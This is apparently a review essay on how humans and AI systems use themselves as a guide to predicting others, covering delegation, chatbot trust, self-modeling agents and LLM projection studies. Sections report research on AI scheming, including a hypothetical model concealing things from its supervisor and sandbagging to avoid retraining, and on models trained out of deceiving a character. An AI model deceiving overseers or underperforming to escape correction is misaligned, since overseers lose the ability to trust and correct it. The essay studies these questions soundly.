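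To test this, they gave participants two sets of problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. Each participant delegated 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or the AI and saw after each whether the answer was right. Participants then decided who should solve ten more problems from each set.

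Half of the participants met the AI as "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others met the same system as a "black box" without human features. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both sets of problems and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group.

These percentages come from groups of only 59 and 58 people. People in a larger first sample, with groups of 150 and 159, also handed everything to the AI less often when it was a black box, but they were no more likely to choose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many people in that sample misjudged which set was harder for people, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. The black-box description also lowered people's general expectations of the AI, which would discourage them from using it for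 everything. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers controlled for this.

More than half of the participants who dealt with Morgan still chose the best policy after 60 results, so full projection can't describe most of them. Those who gave the AI every problem lost little. On the final 20 problems, the best policy should produce about 14.4 correct answers, and giving everything to the AI about 13.2. That difference is hard to notice in one's own results. It would matter much more to an organisation with thousands of tasks, or if the AI were much worse than people at the easy ones.

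The same mechanism can make people give up on a good system. Dewey, a chatbot on the pregnancy and parenting website ParentData, matches each question to a prepared answer that staff have checked. Its typical mistake is to give a sound answer to the wrong question. Asked which car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one, or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

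Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expecting parents five real exchanges with the chatbot Dewey, three with useful answers and then two with useless ones. Half of the parents saw mistakes that other parents had rated as reasonable, and half saw mistakes that were equally useless but stranger. Among those who saw the stranger mistakes, estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more than in the other group, and trust fell 75% more. Afterward, 39% of them chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of them used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the other group.

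The last figures represent about 6 and 15 people, so they are fragile, but the differences in trust are clear. The two groups judged the same chatbot, so at least one of them misjudged it, though it is harder to say which. Most of Dewey's answers are useful, and a strange error doesn't necessarily mean more errors will follow. But the experiment did not compare chatbots that make strange mistakes with ones that make reasonable mistakes, so it can't rule out that strangeness is sometimes a warning sign.

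Dreyfuss and Raux don't call human projection an error. A new user knows little about how an AI works, and comparing it with a person gives her somewhere to start. If she ignored difficulty and judged each kind of task separately, she would avoid the false pattern but need many more results before she could decide anything. This is the same as Hoch's defence of projection, and its strength depends on the model. ChatGPT 3.5 is an old system, and although its performance on school mathematics didn't follow human difficulty, that may not hold for its successors or for other subjects.

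### Generalizing from one answer to another

Most people learn what a chatbot can do by trying it on something and guessing what else it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of people generalizing from a model's right or wrong answer to another question, across 79 tasks from two standard collections of test questions. The guesses followed consistent patterns, and language-processing software could predict them.

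These patterns seem to come from experience with people. He and colleagues report that participants in this research were good at predicting a person's performance on one task from their performance on another, but bad at doing the same for a language model. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, the participants also extended their conclusions from mathematics to physics but not to literature. That makes sense for people, whose skills in mathematics and physics tend to go together.

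Vafa and colleagues found that more capable models, such as GPT-4, can do worse than less capable ones on the questions people choose to use them for, especially when mistakes do more harm. For example, suppose a user gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 10 for a wrong one, so she should use a model only if it is right more than about 91% of the time. She sees a weak model fail an easy question and stops using it, so she loses nothing. She then sees a strong model solve a hard question, concludes that it will be right 95% of the time on a related one, and uses it. If it is actually right 80% of the time, she loses 1.2 points per question on average. She does worse with the strong model, although it is better at nearly everything, because she predicts the weak model's failures more accurately.

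The donor who starts delegating when her AI improves has the same problem. In both cases, the user's confidence grows faster than the system improves. The two results differ in how much they depend on the model. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one that rarely fails on the questions people give it would do less damage even if people generalized just as badly. The problem would disappear only if the model's mistakes matched the pattern people expect, which a higher average score doesn't guarantee.

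### Researchers who look for scheming

AI researchers have far more evidence about AI than the participants in these experiments, but they too have to interpret behaviour that looks human. For example, some study scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research with 1970s attempts to find out whether apes could master human language.

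In the best-known of those projects, the psychologist Herbert Terrace and his colleagues taught signs to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim produced long strings of signs that looked like sentences. In 1979, after studying the videotapes, Terrace concluded that Nim was largely responding to signs his teachers had just made. The teachers had seen a conversation partly because they knew what they would have meant by the same signs.

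Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute want researchers who study AI scheming to avoid three faults they find in the ape research. They say the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for.

The first error is anthropomorphic projection. Suppose a model writes during a task that it had better not let its supervisor find out. A person who wrote that would almost certainly have something to hide and intend to hide it. But a language model has learned from many texts in which people write such things, so the sentence might reflect a goal that steers the model's later actions, or it might be the most likely continuation of a story about secrets. A reader can't tell which from the words alone, just as an owner can't tell from a dog's lowered head alone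 whether it feels guilty or is reacting to a scolding.

Anecdotes make it easier to read human motives into AI, because a researcher who picks the most striking transcript out of thousands has selected it for its resemblance to human plotting. Counting how often such transcripts occur would be more informative, particularly if the researcher also counts how often similar sentences appear when the model has nothing to gain by hiding anything. Without a theory of scheming, it is also unclear what would count as evidence against it. If a researcher treats concealment as scheming, and the absence of concealment as scheming too skilled to detect, no result could show that she is wrong.

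Horowitz's method for dogs suggests a way to test AI models. Suppose a model does badly on a test, and a researcher suspects that it is failing on purpose because it has been told that a high score will lead to retraining. She can keep the test the same and change only the stated consequence of a high score. If the model does badly only when the stated consequence is retraining, the consequence is affecting its behaviour. If it does equally badly either way, the test is probably just hard for it. This wouldn't show whether the model wants anything in the way a person does. But a developer deciding whether to release the model mainly needs to know what it will do, and a biologist can predict what a bat will do without knowing what it is like to be one.

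Guarding against overattribution can produce the opposite error. Like William James's observer of the child, a researcher who expects a deceptive model to hesitate or contradict itself, as a nervous liar might, could miss deception in a model that does neither. De Waal asked which mistake one would rather make, and the answer for AI differs from the answer for apes. Crediting Nim with grammar he didn't have embarrassed some psychologists, but overlooking real deception in a widely used system could do serious harm.

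The comparison also isn't evidence about whether AI systems scheme. Chimpanzees turned out to have less language than their teachers thought, which is evidence about the teachers' methods, so Summerfield and colleagues propose ways to make research on scheming more rigorous. Their criticism applies to the studies that existed in mid-2025. Chimpanzees' capacity for language also changed little during the 1970s, while developers replace their models every few months, so researchers have to repeat even a well-designed test on each new model.

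## AI agents that predict others with their own policy

Machines can also use themselves as a guide to other minds, and some researchers have proposed building something like Humphrey's inner eye into AI. One of them, the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano, starts from the body schema, the simplified model of the body that the brain uses to control movement. This model lets a person with her eyes shut know that her arm is outstretched, although it contains nothing about tendons or muscle fibres. In *The Attention Schema Theory* (2017), Graziano proposes that the brain also keeps a simplified model of its own attention, the process by which it strengthens some signals relative to others. A person attending to an apple draws on this model when she says she is aware of it. The theory tries to explain why people claim to have subjective experience, not how experience arises.

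Graziano thinks the same model of awareness helps people predict each other. A person will sit in a chair only if he is aware of it, for example, and will be angry about a rude gesture only if he noticed it. Graziano concludes that a machine can't be socially competent unless it has a fairly rich model of awareness that it can attribute to itself and others. He calls computers that lack this capacity sociopaths. Futurism reported that he also suggested a reverse Turing test, in which the computer has to tell whether it is talking to a person or another computer.

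Graziano's proposal assumes that a machine's model of its own attention would also fit human attention. A person's model of their own attention plausibly fits other people's, because human brains work alike. But Graziano notes that an artificial system with a different architecture might need a different representation of itself, which could be a poor guide to human attention. A machine could instead learn how human attention works by observing people, and use that knowledge even if none of it were true of the machine. Graziano's argument therefore gives a better reason to build machines that model human awareness than machines that apply the model to themselves.

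Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, using groups of artificial agents that learned together. In their preliminary results, the agents that did best used a model of attention as part of their internal control. But these agents were dealing with other artificial agents, so the result doesn't show that such a model would help an agent deal with people.

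### Running one's own policy from the other's position

In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Raileanu, Denton and colleagues built agents that simulate each other almost literally, and cited Robert Gordon's 1986 paper on simulation as an inspiration. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. Each agent learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, which is computed by a neural network.

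Two agents play a game on a grid. Each can see the whole grid but not the other's goal, and they can't communicate. Their method, Self Other-Modeling, works like this:

1. The agent gives its network the state of the game from its own position, its own goal, and its current guess about the other player's goal. At the start, the guess treats every goal as equally likely. The network returns a probability for each action, and the agent acts on them.
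2. When the other player moves, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position. It swaps the two goals, so that its guess now fills the place where its own goal was.
3. The network's output is now what the agent itself would probably have done in that position with that goal. The agent compares this with the actual move and adjusts the guess, leaving the network alone, to make the actual move more probable. It makes ten such adjustments after each move.
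4. When the game ends, the agent updates the network according to the reward it received.

Suppose the players are collecting coins and the other player steps toward a cyan one. If the agent would make that move 70% of the time when its own goal was cyan and 10% of the time when it was orange or red, the adjustments move its guess about the other player's goal toward cyan.

The agent does well at what Goldman calls quarantine, because the swap keeps it from using its own goal in place of the other player's. But it still processes the inputs with its own policy, as the host with the chilli stew used her own palate.

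The coin game is cooperative, and both players receive the same reward. The grid holds four coins of each of three colours, and each player has a secret colour. The reward is the square of the number of coins they collect together in the first player's colour, plus the square of the number in the second player's colour, minus the square of the number in the remaining colour. They earn 32 if they collect four, four and none, but only 8 if they collect four, one and three. Both players therefore earn much less when one can't work out the other's colour.

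Self Other-Modeling outscored three comparison agents in this game. One had no model of the other player, and two learned to predict the other player's next move without representing a goal. Those two predicted about half of the moves correctly but picked up no more coins of their partner's colour than of the penalised colour.

The second game is competitive. Each player needs certain items for a recipe, and there are only enough for one of them to finish. Self Other-Modeling won about 75% to 80% of games against the comparison agents, but lost by a large margin to an agent given its opponent's true goal. In the third game, one player has to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walks through it. The advantage was smaller here, partly because the agents first had to learn both roles. An agent that had only stood on switches would have no policy for walking to a goal, so it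 couldn't simulate a player doing that.

Across the three games, the agents correctly inferred the other player's goal in roughly 60% to 80% of episodes. Raileanu and colleagues counted a guess as correct only if it stayed right until the end of the game, which excludes lucky guesses along the way.

All of these opponents and partners were similar to the agent. They had learned the same games from the same rewards, and in the competitive game the agent started from the trained network of one of its rivals. Raileanu and colleagues left it to future work to relax "the assumption that the other player is just like the self".

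An agent using this method would probably misread a partner that always takes the nearest coin and ignores colour. If the partner's first few coins are red, the agent will conclude that the partner's goal is red, because that goal would best explain those moves if the agent had made them. More moves might change the guess to another colour, but the agent can't conclude that colour doesn't matter to the partner, because it can't revise its assumption about how much the partner resembles it.

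### Practising with copies and playing with people

An agent can rely on others being like itself without explicitly predicting what they will do. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself, and the policy that gets the most reward with those copies depends on the partner acting as a copy would.

Self-play has produced agents that beat human experts at competitive games such as Go. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why cooperation is harder. In a competitive game, the agent prepares for its opponent's best reply, so a human mistake can only help it. In their example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the agent assumes its partner will make the best choice. It tries for an outcome worth 8 points, but the human chooses differently and both get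 1.

They tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it as often as they can. For each of five kitchen layouts, they recorded 12 to 17 games of two people playing together and trained a network to imitate the players. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with this network as its partner. Other agents trained only with copies of themselves, or with a small population of similar agents.

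The researchers then recruited 60 people online, and each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent that trained with the human imitation scored higher than the other two types in three layouts and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, it was significantly better than both. In some layouts, a person playing with this agent scored more than two people playing together.

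This result depends somewhat on which games are counted. The researchers discarded 41 games because the person did nothing, the game ended early, or the person mostly got in the agent's way, perhaps to see how it would react. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06), though the advantage over the population-trained agents remained.

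In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually relied on everyone moving in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots, so an agent would wait for its human partner to deliver a soup from that pot while the human was filling the other. Carroll and colleagues also used the self-play agents' policies to predict what people would do next, and the predictions were poor.

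Self-play agents did less badly with real people than with a simulated person, and Carroll and colleagues think this was because the real people adapted. In a cramped kitchen, for example, people learned which route the agent always took when carrying soup and kept out of its way. So a human partner can hide an agent's egocentric error by making up for it.

A rough model of people was not always enough either. In the two layouts where the model imitated people least accurately, the agent trained with it lost its clear advantage. A separate program that planned its moves around the model often got stuck in loops when its simulated partner behaved slightly differently from the model's predictions.

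Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their main result, that the human imitation helped only because its erratic play prepared the agent for a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely but didn't rule it out. Later work suggests that variety helps if it includes what people actually do. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), an agent trained with a varied population of self-play partners kept adding onions when a human player wanted to make tomato soup, and the mixed soups were worthless.

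*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports more success with CoMeDi, an agent trained to cover several ways of coordinating. In the ring-shaped kitchen, 25 people played with four kinds of agent. Only CoMeDi's average score beat the 3.25 that people reached with an expert human partner, and the difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). CoMeDi seems to do well partly because it found several conventions that people use.

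*Controllable Complementarity* (2025) still used Carroll's five layouts to study people's subjective preferences in working with an AI. But the agents of 2018 and 2019 were small networks that began with no knowledge of people and trained on one game, often on one layout. Agents built on large language models learn from human writing before they act, which gives them information about people that self-play doesn't provide. This weakens the assumption that a machine can only use itself as a guide to what others will do.

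### Inferring goals with the wrong model of how people decide

The policy in Self Other-Modeling links the other player's goal to that player's moves. Any program that infers people's goals from their actions needs such a link, even if it doesn't use its own policy. The usual link is noisy rationality, the assumption that people choose better actions more often. In the standard version, the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value, so an action worth one unit more is about 2.7 times as likely.

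Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied what happens when a program infers what people value using a wrong model of how they choose. In one of their test cases, a walker on a slippery grid can stop at a nearby square worth 1 or continue past lava to a more valuable one. Suppose the far square is worth 1.5 to her and she has a 50% chance of reaching it, but she thinks her chance is 90%. She expects 1.35 from going on, so she goes. A program that assumes she knows the true odds will conclude that the far square is worth more than 2 to her. This mistake is much like the curse of knowledge, because the program treats its own information about the odds as hers.

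Hong and colleagues found that, in the worst case, a tiny error in a program's model of a person can make its inference about her goal badly wrong. Suppose the possible actions form a continuous range, such as how hard to press a pedal. Then for any set of observed actions, any model of the person, and any margin, however small, there is a possible person who differs from the model by less than that margin, but for whom the squared error in the inferred goal is more than half of the largest possible.

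The proof depends on an unnatural kind of person, whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the program happened to observe. For better-behaved cases, they prove a reassuring bound:

expected squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2/*m*) × average difference between the model and the person

The program measures the difference by how badly the model's probabilities fit the person's choices, averaged over the situations she actually gets into. The constant *m* is positive if, roughly, an action that has started to become less attractive as a goal becomes more valuable doesn't become more attractive again as the goal's value keeps rising. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better shouldn't make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition, so it doesn't hold for everyone.

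Under the condition, halving the error in the model halves the upper bound on the error in the goal. But the bound can be very large for people who plan far ahead. If a person misjudges how the world responds to her actions, the part of the bound that depends on planning is 100 times larger when she values each later step at 99% of the one before than when she values it at 90%.

Hong and colleagues also tested real behaviour. Ten people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad, and the program had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed a skilled pilot would tend to place the pad too close to where they crashed. As the researchers changed the assumed pilot step by step from a nearly perfect one to an imitation of the ten players, the program inferred the pad's location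 more accurately.

This is encouraging, but each step mixed in more of the right answer, so the model improved everywhere at once. A designer who doesn't know the right answer might correct one bias but leave another that had been cancelling it out. Hong and colleagues also warn that relying on the bound when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inferences that no one notices.

### Training a model to represent itself and others alike

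In the work so far, a machine's reliance on likeness is a weakness when its partner is different. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) instead try to increase the likeness to make AI systems more honest. They work at AE Studio, which also collaborates with Graziano, according to its essay *What's Consciousness?*. Their method draws on neuroscience findings that unusually altruistic people show more overlap between their brains' responses to their own distress and to other people's, while people with psychopathic traits show less overlap in response to pain.

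The main test puts a language model in a story with a burglar called Bob. The model's role is to steal an expensive object and keep others from stealing it. The expensive object is in one room and a cheap one is in another, and only the model knows which is where. Bob asks the model which room has the expensive object. Pointing him to the room with the cheap one counts as deception.

The researchers trained the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they refer to. One asks which room you would suggest to yourself if you meant to steal the object, and the other asks which room you would suggest to Bob if he meant to steal it. They ran the model on both prompts and adjusted it to make its internal activations at one layer more alike across the two. The prompts did not specify which room to name. Training three models five times each took about 65 minutes on a single processor.

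The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers, except in the last column. Before training, all three models deceived Bob in nearly every case in the treasure hunt and the escape room, two stories left out of the training.

| Model | Before training | When told to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after | Escape room, after | Correct about Bob's belief, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
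| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 | 99.7 | 59.2 | 100 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100 | 100 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 100 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 95.2 |

The instruction to be honest had no effect, while the training worked well on the two larger models and carried over to the new stories. On a general test of ability, the smallest model's score was unchanged and the other two models' scores fell by about 5%. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that the stories are short and artificial, and they had not yet tried the method on a model that hides its intentions over a long period. All three models are also small and old by 2026 standards.

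A model that doesn't distinguish itself from others at all would be useless for predicting them. The researchers checked for this with a story in which the model and Bob saw the same object in different places, then asked the model where Bob thought the object was. Two models always answered correctly, before and after training. The largest model's accuracy fell from 100% to 95.2% after training, and since there were only two places, its new mistakes were presumably egocentric.

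That test covers only the easiest kind of difference, because the model is told what Bob saw. Projection matters most when nobody has said how the other person differs. In the burglar story, Bob wants the same object as the model, so the model gives the honest answer by treating him like itself. If he had wanted something else, the same habit could have led it to make a sincere but useless recommendation.

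The error formula shows how much less accurate the predictions could become. Suppose a model's preferences correlate 0.4 with a user's, and it starts out giving its own preferences the right weight, 0.4, when it predicts the user's. Its expected squared error is 0.84. If training raised the weight to 1, the error would be 1.20, worse than the 1.00 it would get by ignoring its own preferences. Nobody has shown that the training does this. The example also assumes that a language model uses its own preferences to predict people's, which is a separate question.

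A second experiment shows the trade-off more directly. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent that doesn't know follows it. The researchers rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the wrong landmark, and it learned to do so. They then trained it to have similar activations whether or not the red agent was nearby, while keeping its movements close to what they had been. It then behaved much more like an honest agent. But a blue agent that responds the same way whether or not the red one is there can't use predictions of what the red one will do, either to trap it or to help it.

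Carauleanu and colleagues suggest extending the method to preferences, so that a model represents its own preferences and its user's more similarly, and they warn that this would need careful balancing. The training measures only the distance between the two representations, so it doesn't determine which of them moves. The model's goals could move closer to the user's, or the model could come to represent the user's goals as more like its own.

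## Language models predicting people

A language model learns from human writing, so it could predict people without using itself as a guide, but it is hard to tell from its answers whether it does. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it would sign the supermarket's release in Ross and colleagues' story, and it answers yes. She then asks what share of students would sign, and it answers 70%. Both answers could come from the model's training text, if most people in that text would be happy to appear in a commercial. The answers would then look like the false consensus effect even if the model's own choice had no influence on its estimate.

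Researchers can separate projection from a shared cause of this kind in two ways. One is to compare models that answer differently and check whether those that would sign estimate more signers than those that would refuse. Such a difference is only suggestive, because training text with more willing shoppers would make a model both more likely to sign and more likely to give a high estimate. The other is to change one model's own answer and see whether its estimate changes too. If it does, that is much better evidence of projection, provided that changing the answer gives the model no new information about people.

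A model that projects its own answers onto people is not necessarily making an error, for the reason Dawes gave about people who project. But a model's answer is weaker evidence about students than a student's answer, and it should barely change an estimate based on so much other evidence.

### Telling a model what it chose

*People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2025) gave the four stories from the 1977 study to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, leading models in early 2024. Each model played 40 undergraduates, who were American or Korean and male or female. When the models chose freely, they made the same choice for all 40 characters in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story, which left no characters with the other choice for comparison. The researchers therefore told each model which option it had chosen and asked what percentage of people would agree.

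The table shows how many points higher a model's estimate for an option was when the prompt said the model had chosen that option rather than the other.

| Model | Term papers | Supermarket | Speeding ticket | Space program | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 20.0 | 7.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.0 | 25.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| LLaMA 2 | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 7.5 |
| Mixtral | 0.9 | 40.5 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 13.5 |

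The average gap across the 16 cells is about 11 points, compared with 17 for the Stanford students. Twelve of the gaps were statistically significant, but the tests count the 40 characters as 40 participants, although all 40 are the same model under different names. In the space program story, GPT-4's gap was exactly 20 points for every character.

This experiment offers more than a correlation because it changes something and measures how the estimate moves. However, it changes a sentence in the prompt, not the model's own inclination. That sentence also tells the model that an undergraduate made this choice, which is a reason to raise the estimate a little. And since the model is playing a student, it may be imitating how a student would answer, including the false consensus. GPT-4's results for the supermarket story suggest this. Its gap was 15.5 points when it played Koreans and 1.0 when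 it played Americans, although its own inclinations were the same in both cases. Choi and colleagues also report that the effect appeared when the models chose freely, in the cases where a model gave both answers, but that result is only a correlation.

In their second study, the researchers added reasons for the stated choice, reasons against it, or unrelated text to the prompt before asking for the estimate. These are the gaps for the supermarket story.

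| Model | Nothing added | Reasons for the choice | Reasons against the choice | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.3 | 20.0 | −9.5 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 25.5 | 29.0 | −29.5 | 27.7 |
| LLaMA 2 | 1.0 | 20.0 | −3.3 | 37.0 |
| Mixtral | 40.5 | 47.9 | −33.0 | 40.0 |

A negative gap means that a model estimated fewer signers when told it had chosen to sign. Reasons against the stated choice reversed the gap in all four models, so the estimates followed the arguments in the prompt more than the assigned choice. People's estimates can follow arguments too, but it is harder to explain why unrelated text raised LLaMA 2's gap from 1 point to 37. The effect was easy to create and reverse, so it looks more like sensitivity to wording than a settled habit of reasoning from oneself.

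Asking the models to reason before estimating had mixed results. Claude's gap in the supermarket story fell from 25 points to 7, and to 2 when it also had to reconsider its reasoning. GPT-4's gap stayed at 8 points when it reasoned first but rose to 25 when it reconsidered. The effects of reasoning on LLaMA 2 in this story and on Mixtral in the space program story could be due to chance. Choi and colleagues conclude that the effect is generally smallest with both reasons against the choice and reasoning before the estimate.

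### Judging what students find hard

People who know an answer tend to overestimate how many others know it. Language models know many answers, so exam questions are a good way to test them for the same error. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 4,183 questions whose difficulty was known from real students' results, such as field tests with over 300 medical students per question. They showed 21 models each question with its correct answer and asked how hard students would find the question.

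They scored each model by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the questions in exactly the right order of difficulty and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one. The average was 0.28. GPT-5 scored 0.34, and GPT-4.1, an older model that answers fewer of the questions correctly, scored 0.44. The models also overestimated the students, with ratings clustered at the easy end of the scale.

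Li and colleagues then had the models take the exams and ranked the questions a second time, by how many models failed each one.

| Exam | Questions | Average correlation of models' estimates with difficulty for students | Correlation of models' own failures with difficulty for students | Hardest third for students: share that over 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 70% |
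| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 32% |

Li and colleagues describe the models' own failures as an even worse guide to students than the models' estimates. This is true when the estimates come from the best models, but the average model's estimates are almost as poor a guide as the failures.

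If a model judged difficulty by its own experience, it should rate the questions it fails as harder than those it passes. Li and colleagues tested this by pairing questions a model had failed with questions it had passed and measuring how often it had rated the failed one as harder. The average was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing, and GPT-5 had the highest figure at 67%. The measure is crude for the strongest models, which fail few questions, and a model can get a question right even if it finds it hard. Still, the result counts against the idea that models simply project their own difficulties onto students.

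The comparison between models doesn't fit projection neatly either. Accuracy in judging difficulty rose with ability, then levelled off or fell slightly among the strongest models, whereas the models that know most should judge worst if knowledge itself were the problem. The weakest model, Llama 2 7B, answered about 43% of the questions correctly, and its difficulty ranking correlated only 0.04 with the true one. The models' estimates also agreed more closely with one another than with the students' results, especially among the more capable models. The models learned from much of the same text and may have picked up the same notion of what makes a question look hard, which would explain this agreement.

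Li and colleagues call the models' overestimation a curse of knowledge. The error is in the direction that explanation predicts, but their evidence does little to establish the mechanism. They supplied the answer with every question, as Tullis and Feder did with their students, and seeing the answers may have made the questions look easier. Comparing these estimates with estimates from models that had not seen the answers would test whether it did.

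Asking a model to take a student's point of view did not reliably help. Li and colleagues told the models to judge difficulty as a weak, average or strong student, and each role improved some estimates and worsened others. Averaging over the roles raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. The researchers attribute this gain to random errors cancelling out, because the roles did not make the models better at imitating students when they sat the exams. Models told to answer as weak students usually scored within about one percentage point of their normal results, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the medical exam, with 90.6% instead of 89.5%. However, the instructions barely described what a weak student is like, and the researchers gave the models no examples of real students' mistakes.

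### Leaving out a fact and lacking a skill

A model can also do better than people at setting aside what it knows. In *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Nutchanon Yongsatianchot reports giving GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the moved-violin task that Birch and Bloom gave to Yale students. GPT-5 showed no curse of knowledge. Whether or not the prompt revealed the violin's new location, GPT-5 gave an almost 100% chance that the character would look in the blue container, where the character had left the violin, and a 0% chance for the red container.

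GPT-4o-mini assigned the blue container a probability of only 12% to 35%, apparently because it answered where the violin might be. GPT-4o assigned it 43% when the prompt omitted the violin's location and about 77% when the prompt included it, the opposite of what the curse of knowledge predicts.

GPT-5's result and Li and colleagues' findings can both hold because the tasks require different information. The violin story includes everything needed to work out where the character will look. She put the violin in the blue container and saw nothing after that, so the model only has to disregard one stated fact. An exam question doesn't include any information about which step a seventeen-year-old will get wrong, so a model could disregard the answer completely and still not know. The students in Tullis and Feder's experiment were in a similar position, because they had lost their evidence of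 which questions were hard.

GPT-5 also did worse when Yongsatianchot asked it to predict how the average participant would answer the violin question. It predicted that people would give the blue container 80% to 85%, but participants in Birch and Bloom's study gave it 59% to 71%. The prediction is about halfway between GPT-5's own answer and the participants' answers, as it would be if GPT-5 had started from its own view and adjusted too little.

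The comparison between models also suggests that they project their own answers onto people. In its own answers, GPT-4o-mini misplaced the character's belief, and it made the same mistake when predicting people's answers. GPT-4o's own figures for the blue container were lower than GPT-5's, and the figure it predicted for people was too low. But these are three models from one company, and a model that misunderstands a question will probably misunderstand it both when answering and when predicting people. GPT-5's written reasoning suggests another source of error. In 46% to 62% of cases, it referred to research in which 80% to 90% of people choose the original container. Those studies typically used two containers instead of four, so GPT-5 may have misapplied their findings rather than projected its own answer.

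The violin result also depends on how researchers ask. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested models that play characters in a game. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror and name the warehouse as its hiding place, within earshot of a character who doesn't know the language. A companion asks the character what the mechanics said. The model understands Spanish, but the character shouldn't be able to answer.

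Zhang wrote each scene in two versions that differ only in a hidden fact, such as which object is where. A model that guesses will mention the other version's fact about as often as its own, so subtracting the first rate from the second measures how much the hidden fact affects the reply. A score of 0 means it has no effect, and 100 means every reply reveals it. Because only the model's knowledge differs between versions, a difference in replies is good evidence that this knowledge caused it.

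For 11 models with publicly available weights, the figure was 67 points for speech that the character could not understand and 72 for speech that the character could not hear. Most of the models correctly answered a separate question about what the character could perceive, but the hidden facts affected their predictions just as much in the scenes where they answered correctly. When a character had to choose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact also changed the predicted choice by 49 to 63 points. In the violin task, knowing the true location moved adults' ratings by 11 points in Birch and Bloom's original study and by about 5 in later repetitions. The effect in the models was much larger, though the two tasks differ a good deal.

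Five of the six commercial models Zhang tested, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, stayed at 9 points or below. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when the scene listed only the languages the character knew, but 3 points when it was allowed to reason more. So the strongest models can usually avoid having a character state a hidden fact, as GPT-5 did with the violin.

Some models managed this only in a particular format. Rearranging only the scene's layout raised Gemma-4-31B's figure from 0 to 62 points. Changing the character description raised Qwen3.8-27B's from 9 to 68. When Zhang changed four features of the prompt at once, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points. Yongsatianchot varied the names, colours and objects in the violin story but kept its wording, so GPT-5's perfect score may not hold when the story is told differently.

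Zhang suggests that these models write as a storyteller would. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and report things a character failed to notice. When Zhang asked models to write the character's line as the scene's author, they leaked almost as much as when they played the character. If that explanation is right, the error is more like an author forgetting whose voice she is writing in than a person failing to suppress what she knows.

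### Expecting people to be rational

A model can also misjudge people by expecting them to choose more rationally than they do. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues compared language models' predictions with people's recorded choices between gambles. The predictions were closer than the actual choices to expected value theory, in which people choose the gamble with the highest average payoff. Someone using such a model to forecast how customers will respond to a lottery or an insurance policy would expect them to be more consistent than they are.

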